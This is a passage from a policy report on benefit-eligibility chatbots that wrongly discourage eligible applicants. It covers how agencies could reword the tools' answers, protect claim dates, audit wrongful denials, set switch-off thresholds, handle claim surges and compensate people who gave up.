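As a first indication, five of the ten people Jo and colleagues interviewed accepted the assistant's answers without wanting to check them, although the researchers had stressed that it could be wrong. Others said they would look for the official website or call the SNAP office to make sure. With only ten participants, the share of similar applicants who would accept an answer unchecked could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

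The interviews recorded what people said about a demonstration, not whether they applied. All ten participants already knew SNAP, and someone asking about a benefit for the first time may be more easily discouraged. One participant feared that AI would be more likely than a caseworker to refuse people, and a person with that fear might discount a chatbot's "no" or avoid asking it.

A trial that measures real claims would have to include people who avoid the chatbot. The agency should therefore randomly assign people when they first make contact, before they choose whether to use the chatbot, and count everyone in their assigned group. It also has to wait long enough for slow applicants. In Pennsylvania, more than 85% of the nine-month increase in enrolment had appeared by four months, so an agency that stopped a chatbot trial after two or three weeks could mistake delayed claims for lost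 ones.

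## Repairing the system and the claims it ended

An agency that finds its tool has been turning eligible people away can change the tool's answers, the process around it or how it is supervised. The agency must also decide what it owes to people who have already given up. Most of these repairs have precedents, but few organisations have published results. None of the results below comes from an agency that repaired a tool after finding that it deterred eligible people.

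### Changing the answers

The easiest repair is to rewrite the reply. The chatbot could tell the woman asking about food costs, instead of "probably not": "Your pay is above the usual limit, but childcare costs can reduce the pay that counts, and I haven't asked about yours. Only a claim can settle this, and you can start one here." The estimate is the same, but she now knows which fact is missing and what to do next.

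The US Social Security Administration (SSA) already holds its staff to a similar standard. *Misinformation* (2023), part of SSA's staff manual, gives the example of a caller who explains that his benefit barely supports him and his disabled daughter. An employee tells him that he receives too much to qualify for Supplemental Security Income, but doesn't mention that his daughter might qualify. SSA counts this incomplete answer as misinformation. A chatbot could give the same answer and pass a test that checked only the caller's own eligibility.

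A reply that lists every exception will be long and as hard to read as the rules, so the tool should ask about the few facts that most often change the result.

A tool that links to the application should also make clear that the user has not yet filed a claim, because someone who believes she has applied may wait for a decision that will never come. When New York tested Wanda, a virtual assistant for WIC, the food programme for women, infants and young children, Code for America found that nearly half of users thought they were starting an application.

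When an expected benefit payment doesn't arrive, reapplying may be the wrong step. For SNAP food assistance, reapplying starts a new 30-day process, whereas sending in a late report or a missing payslip may restore the benefit sooner, Guarino explains in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*. More than 5 million people a month check their SNAP balance on an app called Propel, and about 200,000 of them don't receive an expected deposit, mostly because of paperwork. Propel tested a questionnaire with about 1,300 people in California and an AI chatbot with about 1,000 people nationwide. Where possible, both directed users to a smaller fix like these instead of a new application.

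Just over half of the people offered the chatbot used it. In both tests, users got their next deposit sooner than a randomly chosen control group, and more of them got their benefits back within the month. Guarino describes the gains as modest and gives no figures. Staff contacted users whose problems the chatbot couldn't solve, which would be much harder with 200,000 people than with 1,000.

A tool can also respond that it can't answer a question. Nava's chatbot for caseworkers does this, or gives a link instead, when a question is outside its scope. According to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost*, it also quotes source passages unaltered by the language model, so caseworkers can check the summary against the original.

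In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County. About 65% used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 questions each, but use declined over time. Nava found that some caseworkers feared the chatbot's rules were out of date and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. The evaluation estimates that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40% on average, based on a separate experiment with prepared suggestions. The published outcomes do not include how many clients received benefits.

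A system that admits uncertainty serves caseworkers better than applicants. A caseworker who reads "I don't know the answer" can open the manual, but an applicant may leave, so the reply to applicants needs a link to the form or to a member of staff.

### Changing the process

Better wording can't help someone whose question the tool misunderstands. Changes to the process limit what such a mistake costs her.

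| Change | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Count first contact as the claim date | A wrong answer or a long queue costs the person less money | The agency has to record who made contact, and may owe several months of benefit |
| Offer a record to download | The person can prove what the tool told her | Someone who shares her phone may find it |
| Guarantee a route to a member of staff | Staff can deal with unusual cases | It takes staff time, and fails if staff can't see or change the case |
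| Fully review a random sample of people turned away | The agency learns how often real users get a wrong "no" | It needs contact details, consent and caseworkers |

Under SSA's *Use of date of written statement as filing date* (2025), a signed letter stating an intention to claim can fix the filing date before the claimant fills in a form. If someone telephones and can't apply before the end of the month, staff write and sign the statement themselves when this is necessary to prevent a loss of benefits. A chatbot could follow this precedent with a "save today's date" button that asks only for a name and contact details. A deadline for completing the form, such as 60 days, would limit how far back claims could reach.

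The downloadable record should include the date, the version of the tool, the facts the person gave and the answer she received. If the agency adds a code that shows whether anyone has altered the file, it can accept the record later without keeping a copy. The user would then have evidence and keep the anonymity that America.gov and some screening tools offer.

Referring people to staff only helps if the staff can act on their cases. In New York's WIC pilot, state employees on live chat had no access to the systems that held those cases, so they often had to refer applicants to local agencies. The state decided to improve Wanda and the website instead of expanding live chat. That may have been sensible for simple questions, but some applicants will still need to talk to someone. Rutgers (2026) found that some states' SNAP chatbots struggle with complicated eligibility questions and perform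 inconsistently in Spanish, and it recommends clear routes to human help. An agency could promise a callback within two working days and publish how often it fails to make one.

Unemployment insurance provides a model for reviewing decisions to turn people away. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025) explains that US states must take part in a federal programme that checks random samples of refused claims. States draw the samples weekly, and independent state investigators audit them, according to the Department of Labor. But the department's *Supporting Statement Part B* specifies that the programme covers only "formal, documented denial decisions", so it leaves out anyone who gave up after talking to a chatbot.

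An agency could close this gap by offering a full review to one in every 200 people who get a negative answer. Suppose 64,000 people a year get a negative answer and 4,000 of them are eligible. The agency would offer 320 reviews and, if everyone accepted, find about 20 eligible people who had been turned away. Those 20 people would also get their benefits.

### Changing the oversight

In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) recommend that agencies regularly publish how their AI systems perform and use post, online portals and call centres to notify people who may have been affected by an error. They also argue that an agency should be able to return quickly to a process run only by people.

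An agency should publish the number of cases tested and the margin of error alongside the rate of wrong negatives. An example Department of Labor report on refused unemployment claims shows a possible layout. In it, investigators have audited 128 of 24,304 cases for one type of refusal, and the rate of improper refusals is 11.6%, plus or minus about six points. The agency should also publish how often the tool gives no answer, since the error rate can fall when the tool answers fewer cases.

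A published error rate is more likely to change what the agency does if the agency decides in advance how it will respond when the rate gets too high. Suppose it runs 300 eligible test cases each month and switches off eligibility predictions if the tool gets seven or more wrong. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would fail this test in about 3% of months, while one with a rate of 4% would fail in about 96%. The agency should set the limit before launch, because managers will find it harder to admit that the tool has failed once they have announced it as a success. Indiana kept extending its system to more counties after enrolment had begun to fall.

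The case against a fixed limit is that people might do worse without the tool. If the only alternative is a telephone line that answers one call in five, switching off a chatbot with a 10% error rate could increase the number of lost claims. The agency can reduce this risk by removing only the predictions and keeping the general information, the link to the form and the button that saves the date.

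Agencies should also keep their test cases and rerun them whenever the eligibility rules or the underlying model change. For Medicaid, this means testing the new work requirements before they take effect in 2027. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise managers whose staff see the tool's suggestions to investigate any sudden drop in how often staff overrule them.

### When a tool should discourage a claim

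All these repairs would lead more people to apply, including some who don't qualify. An agency therefore needs a rule for deciding when a discouraging answer does more good than harm.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each application costs the agency and the applicant $200 together, and that an eligible person who doesn't apply loses $2,000. If p is the chance that a person qualifies, applying is worthwhile when:

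p × $2,000 > $200

The break-even chance is 10%, so the tool should not discourage anyone whose chance of qualifying is higher than that.

| Chance of qualifying | Benefits lost if 100 such people stay away | Cost if all 100 apply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 30% | $60,000 | $20,000 |

"Probably not" is too broad for this rule because it covers any chance below 50%. It is accurate for people with a 30% chance of qualifying, but the losses from discouraging 100 of them are three times the savings. The rule also requires the tool's estimates to be reliable. For example, about one in ten of the people it gives a 10% chance should qualify.

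The threshold depends on whose costs count. If the applicant bears only $50 of the $200, applying is worthwhile for her if her chance of success is above 2.5%. An applicant with a 5% chance would therefore want to apply, although the combined costs exceed the expected benefit. If the agency presents its tool as helping her, the tool should give her the estimate and let her choose.

An agency running the programme should count the $2,000 as lost when she doesn't receive it, because the legislature has already decided that eligible people should have the money. To object that society loses nothing because taxpayers keep the money is to object to the benefit itself. The threshold is higher for smaller benefits, and would be 50% if the benefit were worth only $400.

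### When more claims make the queue worse

The stronger objection is that each extra application delays everyone behind it. Suppose an office decides 100 claims a day, a claim filed today will wait 20 working days, and the backlog will clear in 80. An extra claim filed today pushes back the 6,000 claims that the office decides in the last 60 of those 80 days. Each waits a hundredth of a day longer, which adds 60 days of waiting in total. If each day of waiting costs an applicant $5, the extra claim costs other people $300.

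The full cost of the application is then $500, and the break-even chance rises from 10% to 25%. A long queue therefore justifies a higher threshold, but not one near 50%.

In an office that never catches up, an extra claim can displace another. Suppose a successful claim is worth $2,000 and half of the people already applying qualify. Inviting someone with a 10% chance of qualifying adds $200 in expected benefits, but displacing a current applicant loses $1,000. The model of Missouri's call centre leads to the same conclusion for a permanently overloaded telephone line.

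A recent surge in British benefit claims was large enough to test the objection. In July 2024 the government announced that most pensioners would need Pension Credit, a top-up for low incomes, to get help with winter fuel costs. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Pension Credit applications and awards* (2026) records 321,035 applications in 2024–25. Which? reports that processing times peaked at 87 working days in December 2024. Some people applied early to get ahead of the backlog, it adds, so the delays led to more claims.

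The department brought in 500 extra staff and cut the backlog from 85,500 claims to 33,700 by late February, as DWP's *Nearly fifty thousand extra pensioners receiving vital Pension Credit support* reports. In the year after the announcement, awards rose by 46% to 181,100, while claims that ended without an award rose by 88% to 163,500, according to Workplace Journal (2025).

These figures imply about 57,000 extra awards and 77,000 extra unsuccessful claims, so roughly 43% of the additional claims succeeded. That is well above both thresholds in the invented example. The surge is imperfect evidence about chatbots, because the prospect of a fuel payment gave people an unusual reason to apply. But it shows that a government can clear a temporary backlog, although people on low incomes waited months.

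AI could make such surges more common. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable sources linked a rise in the number or complexity of requests to the public's use of AI. Nine concerned benefits and social protection. In 87% of all 84 cases, people used language models to write text and did the rest themselves. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

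The collection can't show how common such surges are or how much AI contributed to them, because Schmitz and colleagues looked only for positive cases, and just 25 of the 84 have request numbers over time. They consider the risk highest where a successful request is valuable and complicated procedures have kept demand low. Many benefits fit that description. Simplifying claims and putting a link beside every prediction would remove some of those procedures.

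Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to cope, but worry about how they will do it. Fees, compulsory appointments and closed online services are quick to introduce, but they deter poor and less digitally skilled people most. Governments had responded with such obstacles in 14 of the cases. Some of these obstacles will also stop working against AI agents, as picture puzzles meant to block bots already have. Only people with a capable AI assistant would then get through. A discouraging chatbot could limit demand in the same way without the agency announcing a restriction.

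Greater capacity avoids this problem but takes longer to build. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check which services are exposed before a surge begins and add digital identity checks to the most exposed ones. An agency could then limit each person to one open claim and fill in the claim with facts it already holds. It would still need another way for people without current identity documents to claim.

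Inviting more claims backfires when an agency can't add capacity and the new applicants are less likely to qualify than those they displace. It also does little good when the supply is fixed, as with 40 flats, unless the current list leaves out households in greater need. Governments often budget on the assumption that some eligible people won't claim, and if many more do, they may cut the benefit or narrow eligibility.

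During a backlog, an agency can save people's claim dates immediately and let them complete their applications in stages. This protects the money they may be owed, but it doesn't help anyone who needs food that week. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour when a lack of staff to oversee an AI system delays decisions. But if an agency later reclaimed payments made on that presumption from people who turned out to be ineligible, it could cause the kind of hardship that Robodebt did.

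### Finding people who left no record

Repairs to a tool don't reach people who have already given up. A British pensions error shows how hard it is to find people when the records no longer exist. From 1978 to 2010, a scheme called Home Responsibilities Protection was supposed to protect the state pensions of parents and carers. Some parents missed out because the government had not recorded their National Insurance numbers on their child benefit claims. By the time officials found the mistake, the government no longer held the old claims.

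Officials therefore looked for people with gaps in their National Insurance records who might have qualified, and invited them by letter to check their eligibility online and apply. By the end of March 2025, the tax authority had sent 370,018 letters. Officials had found 12,379 underpayments and paid out about £104 million, an average of £8,377 per person, according to DWP. Jones (2025) reports in *Government ‘as good as gives up’ on mothers missing millions* that the department had expected to reach about 90% of the people affected but later cut that estimate to 8%.

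DWP's *Exploring take-up of missing Home Responsibilities Protection* (2025) reports interviews with 40 people who had been sent a letter but had not applied. Many thought the letter was a scam or irrelevant to them. Most judged their own eligibility instead of using the online checker, and some probably got it wrong. Others left the task to a son or daughter who never finished it. The attempt to correct one error therefore created new points at which eligible people gave up.

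Individual contact seems to have worked much better. The department had separately identified 58 pensioners whose records were wrong and told them so, and 48 of them completed an application. The groups aren't strictly comparable, since officials already knew that the 58 were eligible. Reviewing existing files also reached many more people. DWP's *State Pension underpayments* reports that an exercise on other pension errors found 130,948 underpayments, worth £804.7 million, in the department's own cases.

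An agency whose chatbot kept no records could apply these lessons as follows.

1. **Reconstruct the fault.** Run the old version of the tool on test households to learn which facts triggered the wrong answer, and between which dates. This is possible only if the agency or its supplier has kept the old version.
2. **Ask new claimants.** Some people who gave up will apply later, as Hansen did. A question on the form about earlier advice would identify them at little cost.
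3. **Search other records.** If the tool ignored childcare costs, the agency can look for low-paid parents who received help with childcare but not with food.
4. **Contact likely cases individually.** Staff should telephone as well as write, and send a paper form with the known facts filled in. They should not send people to another screening tool.
5. **Publicise the fault.** A notice should describe the people affected in specific terms, such as parents who asked about food assistance between March and June and were paying for childcare. Television coverage reassured some of the British pensioners that their letters were genuine.

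### Deciding whom to compensate

People found this way will rarely be able to prove what the tool told them. The SSA manual partly addresses this problem, with rules for advice from employees. If no record exists, officials can consider witness statements and a manager's view of how likely the mistake was. They should decide for the claimant unless there is reasonable doubt or clear evidence to the contrary. The employee accused of the mistake does not make the decision, and the agency pays the current claim while it investigates the earlier date.

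The manual excludes general information on the agency's website, and its rules refer to advice from employees. An agency that wanted to cover chatbots would need to change both. Claimants could then have better evidence of wrong advice from a chatbot than from an employee. If tests show that the chatbot's March version rejected every parent who needed the childcare deduction, a mother who says she used it that month has stronger evidence than a neighbour's memory of a visit to an office. A language model's errors are less consistent, so tests could show only how likely a wrong answer was.

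With a lenient standard of proof, the agency will pay some people who never used the tool. Suppose 1,000 people who met the eligibility rules at the time each ask for $2,000 in backdated benefits, and 200 of them never used the chatbot. Requiring a saved transcript would exclude those 200, but also nearly all of the other 800. Paying everyone would deliver $1.6 million to people the tool turned away and $400,000 to people who never used it but would have received the money if they had applied. In the United States, the agency might need Congress to authorise the payments, because wrong advice does not by itself entitle anyone to public money.

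The agency should publish the number of people it compensates alongside its estimate of how many it wrongly turned away, so that nobody mistakes the number of payments for the size of the harm. If it estimates 1,800 wrongful denials and compensates 150 people, it has reached about 8% of those affected.
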